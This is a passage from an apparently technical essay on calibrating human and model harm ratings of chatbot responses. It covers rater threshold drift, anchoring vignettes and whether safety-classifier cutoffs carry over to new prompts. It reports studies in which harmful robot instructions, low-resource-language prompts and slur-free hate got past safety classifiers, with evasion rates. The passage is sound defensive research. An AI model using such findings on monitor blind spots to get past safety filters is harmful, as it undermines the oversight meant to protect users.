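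A language model's threshold for flagging a comment can shift with the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, most of the nine models became less ready to flag comments, and the change was significant for four. For those four, the odds of choosing a lower rating over the next higher one rose by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. If the choice had been even, the chance of the higher rating would fall from 50 percent to between 43 and 35 percent. A developer who changed the question order between two rounds of labelling could therefore mistake a shift in the threshold for a change in the chatbot. Asking the questions one at a time left the models' thresholds largely unchanged.

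### When harmful responses become rare

A rater's threshold can also depend on what else the rater has seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify coloured dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it, and when they told people to resist it and paid them for doing so.

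This could affect any project that labels a chatbot's responses while making it safer. In Safe RLHF, for example, harmful responses became rare over three rounds of training, and raters might have begun to call milder responses unsafe as a result, making the chatbot look less safe than it was.

*Range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965, offers an explanation. As Strueder, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Never … Often?*, summarise it, a rating is a compromise between two comparisons: where an item lies between the lowest and highest items in its context, and how it ranks among all of them. If both count equally, then

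impression = ½ · (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + ½ · (share of the other items that rank below it)

Suppose a rater sees 11 responses with harms from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, and calls a response unsafe if its impression is above 0.5. A response with a harm of 4 has a range value and a rank value of 0.4, so its impression is also 0.4 and the rater calls it safe. The threshold is at a harm of 5, and the rater calls five of the 11 responses unsafe.

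The developer then improves the chatbot, and the next 11 responses have harms of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 7 and 10. The response at 4 still has a range value of 0.4, but eight of the other ten responses now rank below it, so its impression rises to 0.6 and the rater calls it unsafe. The threshold has fallen to between 3 and 3.5, and the rater calls four of the 11 responses unsafe. With the old threshold, the rater would have called two unsafe, so the shift hides much of the improvement.

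Extreme items have the opposite effect. If the first batch also contained a response with a harm of 20, the rater's impression of the response at 6 would drop from 0.60 to 0.42, and the rater would call it safe. One extremely harmful example, perhaps included to test attention, could make a rater more lenient about the rest of the batch.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two experiments that reproduced the shift with colours, and found that range-frequency theory could predict its size and timing. Levari (2022) likewise argues that range-frequency effects can explain the shift, and can also eliminate it. A developer might therefore be able to hold a rater's threshold steady by controlling the mix of responses in each batch, though this would need testing on judgements of harm.

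The theory also suggests that the raters' thresholds in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus are specific to its unusual mixture of comments, because Kennedy and colleagues deliberately oversampled both hateful and supportive ones. Their raters judged 26 comments in a row, whereas the language models seem to have judged each comment in a separate request. This difference in context may partly explain why the models flag comments more readily.

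Rarity can also raise the threshold. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they miss more targets when targets are rare because they become more reluctant to say that an ambiguous object is one. Checking a long answer for one dangerous sentence resembles a search, while judging the tone of a short joke is closer to sorting coloured dots. If harmful responses became rarer, raters could therefore become stricter on one task and laxer on another. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) adds that the effect appears with both perceptual and social judgements, but some findings suggest that social context shapes it, so no standard correction is likely to work for every project.

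### Are comparisons immune to drift?

If only the threshold moves, comparisons are unaffected, because they do not depend on it. A rater whose threshold falls from 5 to 3 over six months could make the same comparisons throughout, while labelling a response at 4 "safe" in January and "unsafe" in June. This stability is useful for ordering responses, but it prevents the comparisons from revealing the drift. A developer who fits one cutoff to labels from all six months will get a threshold somewhere between the rater's old and new ones. A reject option is affected by drift just as labels are, because its zero point is the rater's current standard.

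Some evidence suggests that context moves the threshold without changing perception. Strueder and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Wänke in which students reported how often they went to the cinema. Their ratings on a verbal scale depended on whether they thought the study was about students or about city residents, who go less often, but the number of visits they reported did not. In two studies of their own, Strueder and colleagues found that people's ratings of how often they flossed or washed their hands depended on how they thought they compared with experts' advice and with other people, even after accounting for the numbers they gave. A rater who calls a response harmful may likewise partly mean that it is worse than most.

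Perception may also shift. In another task in the 2025 colour study, people judged how similar colours were, with no mention of categories. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that perceived similarity changed when 90 percent of the colours came from one category. If harm behaves the same way, context can change the gaps that comparisons measure. In the range-frequency example, the difference in impression between responses at 3 and 4 grows from 0.10 in the first batch to 0.15 in the second, because more responses fall in that part of the scale. If raters compare those impressions and the noise stays the same, a pair that split 73 to 27 in the first batch would split about 82 to 18 in the second. The order of the responses would stay the same, but the unit of the scale would change, so a cutoff from the first batch would no longer fit the new scores.

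*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that comparisons are not especially repeatable either when people repeat them after three days, and a shifting threshold cannot explain that. To measure how far the threshold has shifted, the developer has to have raters label some of the same responses again months later, which is one use of anchor items.

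## Anchoring vignettes as a test of raters' thresholds

If a rater calls more responses unsafe in June than in January, the rater may have become stricter or the responses may have become more harmful. Survey researchers face the same ambiguity when people in one country report worse health than people in another. One remedy is to ask respondents to rate a few fixed examples as well as themselves.

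### Measuring political say in China and Mexico

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

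The same people also rated five fictional characters who lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". Descriptions like these are called *anchoring vignettes*. Moses has the same amount of say whoever rates him, so if Chinese respondents rate his say higher than Mexican respondents do, they are probably using the answer categories differently. 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than Moses. Measured against the vignettes, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese.

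This fits the two political systems, but no instrument measures political say directly. Eyesight is easier to check. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and tested a random half of them with an eye chart. The chart showed clearly worse eyesight in China. The raw answers showed no difference between the countries, but the answers corrected with vignettes also showed worse eyesight in China. The chart uses a different scale from the answers, so the comparison checks the direction of the correction but not its size.

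### Recoding a rating by its place among the vignettes

The simplest correction replaces a person's own rating with its place among that person's vignette ratings. Three vignettes give seven places: below the lowest vignette (1), level with it (2), between the lowest and the middle (3), and so on, up to above the highest (7). J vignettes give 2J + 1 places. Suppose Ana and Ben give these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

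| Person | Moses | Jane | Alison | Own rating | Recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Ana and Ben both rate their own say as 3, but Ana thinks she has less say than Jane, while Ben thinks he has more. The recoding uses only the order of each person's ratings, so how Ana or Ben spaces the answers does not affect the result.

Ties lose information. If someone gives Moses, Jane and themselves a 2 and Alison a 4, the recoded answer could be 2, 3 or 4. Ties would be very common with safe/unsafe labels, because raters would have only two answers to choose from for three examples.

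### The CHOPIT model

The recoding also requires every respondent to rate every vignette, and it doesn't account for random error. King and colleagues therefore built a statistical model as well, the *compound hierarchical ordered probit* (CHOPIT), which is an ordered probit whose cutpoints vary with the respondent's characteristics.

Let X(i) stand for the characteristics of person i, such as country, age, sex and education, and let a(j) be the position of vignette j. Then

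perceived own level = β·X(i) + error

perceived level of vignette j = a(j) + error

first cutpoint: c(i, 1) = γ(1)·X(i)

later cutpoints: c(i, k) = c(i, k − 1) + exp(γ(k)·X(i))

The coefficients β describe how the true level differs between groups, and the coefficients γ describe how the cutpoints differ. The exponential function is always positive, which keeps the cutpoints in order. Each respondent's cutpoints are the same whether a question is about the respondent or about a vignette.

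Own ratings alone cannot separate β from γ, because a group with more say and a group with lower cutpoints would both choose higher answers. The vignette ratings depend on γ but not on β, so we can estimate the cutpoints from them and then estimate β from the own ratings. In practice, software estimates all the parameters together by finding the values that make all the answers most probable.

An ordinary ordered probit estimated that Chinese respondents had 0.67 units more say than Mexican respondents of the same age, sex and education, where one unit is the spread of the error in people's perceptions of their own say. CHOPIT placed the cutpoint between "no say" and "little say" 1.06 units lower in China than in Mexico, and estimated that the Chinese respondents had 0.36 units less say than the Mexican ones.

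Because the cutpoints depend on measured characteristics, researchers can show the vignettes to only some respondents and apply the correction to all. The drawback is that two people with the same measured characteristics get identical cutpoints. A later extension adds a personal shift that moves all of one person's cutpoints up or down together.

### Two assumptions and how they fail

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each person applies the same cutpoints to the vignettes as to their own situation. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a given vignette at the same point on the scale, apart from random error. CHOPIT implements response consistency by using one set of γ for both kinds of rating, and vignette equivalence by omitting the index i from a(j).

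King and colleagues also give a stripped-down version with continuous ratings and no random error, which makes the effect of a failure easy to see. With the milder of two vignettes at 0 and the worse one at 1,

own level = (own rating − rating of milder vignette) / (rating of worse vignette − rating of milder vignette)

Suppose a person's pain lies exactly halfway between the two vignettes, so the right answer is 0.5.

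| Situation | Milder vignette | Worse vignette | Own pain | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 |
| The person plays down their own pain (no response consistency) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| The person finds the milder vignette worse than others do (no vignette equivalence) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Both failures produce the same error, so the corrected level does not show which assumption is wrong. If most people in a country share either habit, the correction makes the country look healthier than it is.

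Vignette equivalence failed in an unexpected way when King and colleagues tested questions in sub-Saharan Africa. Some people thought that anyone who would consider running 20 kilometres must be strange, perhaps even mentally ill, so they would have judged such a runner less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

### Tests that use outside evidence

Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, tested whether people apply the same cutpoints to themselves and to others (response consistency) by showing them vignettes that described their own health. In December 2008 about 1,600 members of an American Internet panel rated their problems in several areas of health and answered detailed questions, such as how long they took to fall asleep. Three months later they rated three fictional characters in each area, one of whom was described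 using the respondent's own answers from December. If that description is complete and response consistency holds, respondents' ratings of themselves and of this character should have the same distribution. Voňková, one of the researchers, reports the results for five areas in a thesis, *The Use of Subjective Survey Data* (2011).

| Area | Said they had no problem | Said their double had no problem | Correlation between the two ratings |
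|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 25.0% | 26.6% | 0.59 |
| Mobility | 57.5% | 58.6% | 0.51 |
| Low mood | 39.5% | 44.8% | 0.53 |
| Concentration | 41.2% | 30.2% | 0.33 |
| Breathing | 69.5% | 50.0% | 0.46 |

Only the sleep ratings passed the test in the full sample. The mobility ratings also passed among people who saw their double before the other two characters, which suggests the order of the vignettes affected the answers. For breathing and concentration, people thought their doubles were considerably worse off than themselves.

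People may have rated their doubles as worse off than themselves because they judge themselves more leniently, although the results for low mood point the other way. The descriptions may also have been incomplete. People's ratings of their own concentration correlated at 0.61 when they repeated them after three months, but at only 0.33 with their ratings of the double, whose description was long but probably still left things out. Noisier vignette ratings would also have made the doubles look worse, because most people are near the healthy end of the scale, which leaves more room for errors towards the unhealthy end.

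In a further analysis, the spacing between cutpoints did not differ significantly between own ratings and doubles in any of the five areas. But the overall position did differ in four areas, which could mean that the cutpoints had shifted or that the descriptions sounded better or worse than the real condition. Kapteyn and colleagues think the descriptions are the more likely cause.

Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, used objective measures of cognitive and physical functioning in a sample of older English people. If such measures fully capture a person's true level, any remaining differences between groups' self-ratings must come from their cutpoints, and researchers can compare these with the cutpoints that the vignettes imply. The paper rejected response consistency for both kinds of functioning, though a weaker test that relied on fewer assumptions did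 not reject it for cognition. As in the experiment with doubles, a rejection could also mean that the measures had missed part of what people were rating.

### Tests that use only the ratings

Researchers can test vignette equivalence without an outside measure. If two groups differ only in their cutpoints, they should perceive the same gap between any two vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that the gaps varied systematically between groups, for both cognitive and physical functioning.

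*Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models with anchoring vignettes* (Greene, Harris and colleagues, 2020) contains an example of such a pattern, in ratings of three pain vignettes by 3,802 people aged 50 to 80 in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE). Among those aged 50 to 65, 74 percent rated the mildest vignette as no pain or mild pain, and 19 percent rated the middle one that way. Among those over 75, the figures were 70 and 24 percent. The same cutpoint separates mild from moderate pain for both vignettes, so shifting that cutpoint would have moved both percentages in the same direction. The older people may have perceived the vignettes differently, or their answers may have been noisier, which would pull both percentages towards 50.

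In *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model*, Peracchi and Rossetti (2013) test both assumptions together. Suppose a survey has three possible answers, one vignette, and two groups, men and women. For each group, the answers determine how far each of the two cutpoints is from the average person's own level and from the vignette, in units of the noise. That makes eight distances. If both assumptions hold, seven numbers are enough to generate all eight, so there is one condition to test. The gap between the women's cutpoints divided by the gap between the men's must be the same for own ratings as for the vignette.

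Peracchi and Rossetti applied their test to the SHARE pain ratings and were less likely to reject the assumptions when they used only one of the three vignettes. This is weak support for using a single vignette, because the test then has little to check. In simulations with 250 respondents and one vignette, Greene and colleagues found that the test rejected vignette equivalence in only 6 to 7 percent of samples when equivalence was false, about as often as when it was true.

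Greene and colleagues developed separate tests for the two assumptions and ran them on all seven combinations of the three pain vignettes. They rejected response consistency for all seven and vignette equivalence for four. In their simulations, a failure of vignette equivalence often made the test for response consistency reject too, so the higher count may not mean that response consistency is the weaker assumption. They suspect that vignette equivalence is the bigger problem in practice.

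Ratings alone cannot reveal a constant shift that affects only people's ratings of themselves. If women play down their own pain by the same amount at every level but rate the vignettes normally, their answers are identical to those of women who are in less pain. The shift cancels in the same way as a prompt offset, and more vignettes would not help. A test can detect it only by assuming a particular formula for the cutpoints, as Greene and colleagues do, and then a wrong formula may look like a failed assumption. Detecting the shift reliably takes outside evidence, such as an eye chart.

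CHOPIT can also fail when both assumptions hold, because it adds assumptions about the shape of the errors and the cutpoints. Van Soest and Voňková (2012), in *Testing Parametric Models Using Anchoring Vignettes against Nonparametric Alternatives*, checked whether the model could reproduce the recoded ratings of about 4,370 SHARE respondents in each of six areas of health. The standard model failed in all six. A version that let the cutpoints shift from person to person did better, especially for concentration, but still failed every test for breathing, mobility and sleep.

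The extended model's errors were small, however. When van Soest and Voňková sorted the recoded ratings into four groups, the predicted shares were off by at most about 1 percentage point for pain, concentration and depression, and by 2.4 points for breathing. In southern Europe, 84 percent of people rated their breathing better than any vignette character's, compared with 64 percent further north. The model predicted 83 and 66 percent. With thousands of respondents, a test can reject a model even when its errors are too small to change any conclusions.

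### The case for imperfect anchors

Supporters of the method reply that the assumptions do not have to hold exactly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to using the method, argues that the correction removes any bias that a person's self-ratings share with their ratings of the characters in the vignettes. If someone understates their own problems by 3 points and a character's by 2, their corrected self-rating is off by 1 point instead of 3. The correction increases the error only if the gap between the two biases is larger than the original bias in the self-rating. According to the guide, this is probably rare because the same person gives both ratings.

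The eye chart comparison supports this view. So does a study of Irish students that Voňková describes, in which vignettes brought ratings of problem drinking closer to the amounts students said they drank. The breathing results from the doubles experiment are less reassuring. If people rated their own breathing without bias but the descriptions sounded worse than the real condition, correcting with those descriptions would have introduced an error.

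Supporters also argue that researchers can write better vignettes. The guide recommends concrete vignettes that differ in only one respect, describe levels close to the respondents' own, and appear in random order. It also advises researchers to test vignettes first and drop any that people rank in an unexpected order. Kapteyn and colleagues likewise want researchers to develop vignettes through experiments before using them. Voňková points out that writing them is difficult, because a description must be complete enough for everyone to understand it the same way but short enough for people to read carefully.

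### Carrying the method over to harm

When people rate chatbot responses, the responses that a developer wants to label replace the raters' own health, and a few fixed responses, the *anchor items*, replace the vignettes.

Response consistency then means that a rater applies the same cutpoints to the anchor items as to the other responses. This assumption is more plausible here than in a health survey, because raters see only chatbot responses and have no reason to play down their own condition. It could still fail if raters recognise the anchor items as a test and take more care over them, if the anchors cover a different topic from the other responses, or if raters see the two sets months apart.

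Vignette equivalence, the assumption that all raters see an anchor item as equally harmful apart from random error, is harder to believe. A health vignette can state how far someone can walk, but raters have to judge how harmful a response is, and their judgement can depend on what they know. The *Anchoring Vignettes* guide accepts that the method does not work for school tests, because pupils' answers to a common question depend on their knowledge and on how they interpret it. Harm ratings may have the same problem. A chemist may notice that a vague answer lacks only one easy step, while other raters see nothing dangerous in it.

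Unlike health surveys, annotation projects can already link raters to one another through ordinary responses that several of them rate. The common reference set in the Measuring Hate Speech project is close to a set of anchor items. Special anchor items are still useful because they stay the same for months and across projects, and a policy team can rule on each one.

### An example with three anchor items

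Suppose a company uses three responses about locks as anchor items. The mildest explains how a lock works, the middle one lists the tools for picking it, and the worst gives full instructions for opening a neighbour's door. Two raters, P and Q, label the anchor items and then both call a new response, X, unsafe.

| Rater | Mildest | Middle | Worst | Rater's threshold | "Unsafe" places X | "Safe" would place X |
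|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | safe | safe | unsafe | between middle and worst | above the middle anchor | below the worst anchor |
| Q | safe | unsafe | unsafe | between mildest and middle | above the mildest anchor | below the middle anchor |

P tolerates the middle anchor, so P's "unsafe" label implies that X is worse than the middle anchor. Q's label implies only that X is worse than the mildest anchor. An "unsafe" label is therefore stronger evidence of harm when it comes from the more lenient rater, and a "safe" label is stronger evidence of safety when it comes from the stricter one, but a majority vote would count both raters' labels equally.

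If the company's guideline permits the mildest anchor and forbids the middle one, its threshold lies between them. P's "unsafe" label then shows that X breaks the guideline, but a response that P labels "safe" might still break it. The company could retrain P or get a second opinion on the responses P labels safe.

Both assumptions matter. X may be less harmful than the middle anchor if P is stricter about X than about the anchor items, or if P called the middle anchor safe only because P did not recognise one of the tools.

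Random error also makes one label for each of three anchors a poor measure of a single rater's threshold. Suppose neighbouring anchors lie two spreads apart, where a spread is the standard deviation of a rater's perceptions, and P's threshold is halfway between the middle and worst anchors. P then labels each of those two correctly 84 percent of the time, and gives the full pattern in the table only 71 percent of the time.

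### Choosing the anchor items

Anchor items near the expected thresholds are the most informative. If they are all close to a rater's threshold and their positions are known, the threshold estimate from n labels has a standard error of about 1.25/√n spreads. This is 0.72 spreads for three labels and 0.25 for 25. Each label should be for a different text, so that raters cannot rely on memory.

Developers should be careful with extreme examples, which reveal little about raters' thresholds because nearly everyone labels them the same way. Extreme examples may also shift those thresholds by making the rest of a batch seem milder. If a developer includes them anyway, every rater should see the same number.

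Each topic probably needs its own anchors, since raters may be strict about drugs and lenient about insults. Scattering the anchors among ordinary responses makes them harder to recognise and helps show whether a threshold moves during a session. The survey guide recommends asking for people's own ratings before the vignettes so that the vignettes do not influence those ratings. An annotation project that tracks thresholds over time cannot follow this advice, so it should at least use the same arrangement in every round.

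CHOPIT predicts cutpoints from characteristics such as age and country because each survey respondent gives only a few answers. A safety rater may label hundreds of responses, so a developer can estimate that rater's threshold directly, without assuming that people of the same age and country have the same threshold.

### A study that would test the method

A suitable experiment could use 40 raters and two topics, such as drugs and weapons, with 25 anchor items per topic scattered among ordinary responses. The raters would label everything once. Three months later they would label the anchor items again, with half replaced by new ones of similar harm to limit the effect of memory.

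To test response consistency, researchers could randomly assign half the raters to see a text as a marked calibration example and the other half to see it as an ordinary response. If the share of "unsafe" labels differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain, that would mean raters treat anchor items differently. Health researchers have no equally clean test, because they have to turn a person's condition into a description, whereas a chatbot response is already a text. Another check would be to estimate thresholds from the drug anchors and see how well those thresholds predict the same raters' labels on weapons.

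Comparisons would help to test vignette equivalence. If two groups of raters reliably rank a pair of anchors in opposite orders, they perceive at least one anchor differently, and the researchers should drop or rewrite the pair. This test would not detect a group that sees every response as worse by the same amount, but such a uniform shift hardly matters for predicting labels.

The main result would be how well the method predicts labels on held-out responses. The researchers should compare three models: one with a single threshold for all raters, one that estimates each rater's threshold from the anchor items, and one that estimates it from the same number of ordinary shared responses. If the last two predict equally well, a developer who needs labels only once can do without special anchor items.

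The repeat after three months would measure drift in the raters' thresholds. With 25 anchor labels on each occasion, the standard error of the change in one rater's threshold is about 0.35 spreads, so a shift of half a spread would be hard to distinguish from chance. For the average of all 40 raters, the standard error falls to about 0.06 spreads. The experiment could detect that the team had become stricter by half a spread, but it would need many more labels to identify which raters had changed.

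## Whether a cutoff carries over to new prompts

Anchor items can show where raters draw the line on drugs or weapons, but chatbot users will send many prompts that no rater has seen. A cutoff that a developer fits on some prompts *transfers* if its rates of misses and false alarms stay the same on others, and a safety filter must keep both rates steady. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of attempts to get around safety training, uses the narrower term *calibration transfer* for a threshold that keeps its intended false-alarm rate when the harmless traffic changes.

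### Three ways transfer fails

Suppose a preference model's scores average 1.5 for unsafe responses and −1.5 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A cutoff of 0 misses 7 percent of the unsafe responses and blocks 7 percent of the safe ones. On a new set of prompts, the responses are just as harmful, but the model scores them all 1 point lower because the prompt offsets differ. The same cutoff now misses 31 percent of the unsafe responses and blocks 0.6 percent of the safe ones. Moving it to −1 would restore both rates.

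A cutoff can also fail when the scores are right, because people apply different standards in different contexts. Suppose equal scores always mean equal amounts of dangerous detail, and responses in each context are spread evenly from −3 to 3. Raters judge answers to direct questions unsafe above 0, but crime fiction unsafe only above 1. A cutoff of 0 makes no errors on the direct questions but blocks a quarter of the safe fiction. A cutoff of 1, fitted on fiction, would miss a third of the unsafe answers to direct questions.

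A cutoff can change on a new prompt because raters apply a different standard or because scores aren't comparable across prompts. Safe/unsafe labels don't show which happened, but asking raters to compare responses to different prompts might. Suppose a story and a direct answer have the same score. If raters find them equally harmful but label only the direct answer unsafe, the scores are comparable and the raters' standard has changed.

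The mix of responses can change too. The cutoff of 0 in the earlier example misses 7 percent of unsafe responses and falsely blocks 7 percent of safe ones. If half the responses in the original data were unsafe, 93 percent of those it blocked were unsafe. If only one response in 100 is unsafe on the new prompts, both error rates stay at 7 percent, but only 12 percent of the blocked responses are unsafe. Strictly speaking, the cutoff has transferred, but it is no longer a good choice because the cutoff that makes the fewest errors is now 1.5. The error rates themselves change if the new safe responses score closer to the cutoff. If their average score were −0.5 instead of −1.5, the filter would block 31 percent of them.

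### Safety cutoffs on new inputs

In recent tests of safety classifiers, some cutoffs clearly failed to carry over to new prompts. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. The researchers chose a cutoff that raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When they changed the request templates and the format of the source documents, the cutoff flagged 7.8 percent of one model's harmless replies and 35.9 percent of the other's. Chance in the calibration sample is unlikely to explain this, because zero alarms in 192 independent replies would normally rule out a true rate above about 1.6 percent. The stricter cutoff also reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Templates and formats changed together, so the test does not show which change caused the false alarms.

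*UniGuard* (2026) tests a classifier that decides only when its confidence passes a threshold, and passes other cases to a human or a stronger model. The researchers tuned the threshold so that the classifier would decide at least 80 percent of cases. On three unfamiliar benchmarks it decided only 34 to 42 percent. A version with an extra training term for calibration decided 73 to 78 percent, so training can help a threshold carry over to new benchmarks, at least in how often the classifier decides.

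A developer can repair a failed cutoff by moving it only if the scores still rank the new cases well. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a harm score for prompts from the internal activity of three language models, using a direction in that activity that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in ten widely written languages. In languages with little online text, such as Swahili and Khmer, the score still separated the two kinds fairly well, but harmful prompts scored lower. Cutoffs from the widely written languages could therefore fit badly, and one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved them.

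In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), resetting the cutoffs for new prompts worked better for one group of harmful instructions than for another. The researchers set the cutoffs of several safety classifiers on harmless chat prompts, then reset them on 71 harmless instructions for robots. This closed most of the gap for one group, whose scores were almost perfectly separated from those of harmless instructions. The scores separated less well for a group with less obvious harm, and between 50 and 90 percent of runs still got past every classifier when the cutoff allowed one or two false alarms in 71. Allowing seven false alarms lowered this to 13 to 62 percent, but flagged up to 13 of 51 other harmless instructions. With so few examples, the strict cutoffs depended on the one or two highest-scoring harmless instructions.

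Sometimes no cutoff separates harmful texts from harmless ones well. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a hateful statement quoted in order to criticise it. The table gives some results for a toxicity classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 and for Qwen3Guard-8B, a newer model for moderating chatbots. *Ranking* is the chance that a system scores a hateful text above a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.50.

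| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed | Classifier: ranking | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% | 0.53 | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% | 0.62 | 25.6% | 12.3% | 0.82 |
| Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% | 0.56 | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |

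The classifier's typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a fixed cutoff produced more misses in French and more false alarms in Portuguese. A separate cutoff for each language would balance the two kinds of error but remove few of either, because the classifier's ranking of texts is close to chance in both languages. Qwen3Guard has the same problem in Arabic, but not in the other three languages. Error rates are probably lower in ordinary use, because the texts are deliberately difficult and Qwen3Guard's makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds its own safety systems.

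A developer can check for changes without labels by monitoring the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares recent scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. After an alarm, a second component reweights the old calibration data to suit the new inputs, but this often failed in the researchers' tests. A developer also can't identify the cause of a change from scores alone. If the average harm score rises by 1, users may be asking for worse things, or the offsets may have changed. A few hundred new labels would distinguish these cases, which require different responses.

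### Better at ranking, worse at selecting

The classifiers above learned from labels, but a preference model trained on comparisons within prompts has a more basic problem, because its training does not determine the prompt offsets at all. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how much this matters by pooling the responses to many prompts, keeping the 30 percent with the best scores, and averaging the human ratings of those kept. The ratings are of helpfulness, from 0 to 4, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm.

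Their main experiment changes one term in the training. When a model learns to predict ratings, its average squared error on the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors + (mean score − mean rating)²

Suppose two responses have ratings of 3 and 1, and scores of 5 and 3. Both errors are 2, so their variance is 0 and all of the mean squared error of 4 comes from the last term. Without that term, these scores would have zero loss, and the prompt offset could take any value, as it can under Bradley-Terry.

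Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models of two sizes on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, in three versions. The first version used both parts of the error, the second dropped the last term, and the third kept that term but took the mean rating from another prompt chosen at random. They repeated each version five times and tested on 1,123 new prompts.

| Size, in parameters | Training | Pairs within a prompt in the right order | Mean rating of responses kept |
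|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct means | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Other prompts' means | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | No means | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct means | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Other prompts' means | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | No means | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both model sizes, the version without means ranked responses to the same prompt best but kept worse responses than the version with correct means. The average score of the kept responses was lower by 0.118 points for the larger model and 0.095 for the smaller one, and the difference had the same sign in all five repetitions. Keeping responses at random gives an average of 2.850, and perfect selection gives 3.808. A developer who chose the version of the larger model with the highest accuracy on pairs would have gained 0.8 percentage points of accuracy but lost about an eighth of the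 gap between random and perfect selection.

A second experiment used preference pairs from HelpSteer2. The larger model trained with correct means kept responses that were rated 0.180 points higher than those a Bradley-Terry model kept. Their accuracies on pairs were close, at 68.1 percent for the first model and 66.8 percent for the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is less direct because the models differ in more than the offset.

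### Removing the offsets makes selection worse

If prompt offsets are arbitrary, removing them seems like an improvement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on six existing preference models. For each prompt, they generated 12 reference responses with two small language models, then subtracted the references' mean score from the score of each response they wanted to judge. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

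The subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2, where it changed half of the selected responses. The new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Before the subtraction, the model's selection had beaten a random one by about 0.44 points, so the drop of 0.33 removed about three-quarters of its advantage.

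Skywork-Reward-V2 learned only from pairwise preferences, as did two of the other five models, which lost 0.15 and 0.26 points after the subtraction. The three models trained on ratings lost between 0.07 and 0.15. The preference-trained models' scores evidently contained some accurate information about which prompts had received good answers, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not require this. Subtraction also hurt all six models on a test of following instructions and five of them on news summaries, with no clear change for the sixth. Two commercial language models that rated responses directly also selected worse responses after the subtraction, as did WildReward, whose training on ordered categories should make its scores comparable between prompts.

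Offsets can be useful without giving a cutoff that carries over to new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts, then applied it to other prompts.

| Where the cutoff applies | Share of responses kept | Share of kept responses rated below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half of HelpSteer | 30–32% | 0.4–3.1% |
| Other half of HelpSteer | 26–35% | 0.4–3.1% |
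| HelpSteer2, five models | 46–60% | 3.4–8.5% |
| HelpSteer2, sixth model | 32–33% | 3.5–3.6% |

The cutoff carried over well to similar prompts, but on HelpSteer2, a later dataset from the same series, five of the six models kept far more responses. That could be correct if HelpSteer2 has better answers, but the share of poor responses among those kept also rose. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. A five-point rise may be tolerable for helpfulness, but it would be a serious failure for a safety filter if the share of released responses that were unsafe went from 1 percent to 6 percent. HelpSteer2 also had different raters and a different rating procedure, so some of the change may come from the ratings.

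### Where the information comes from

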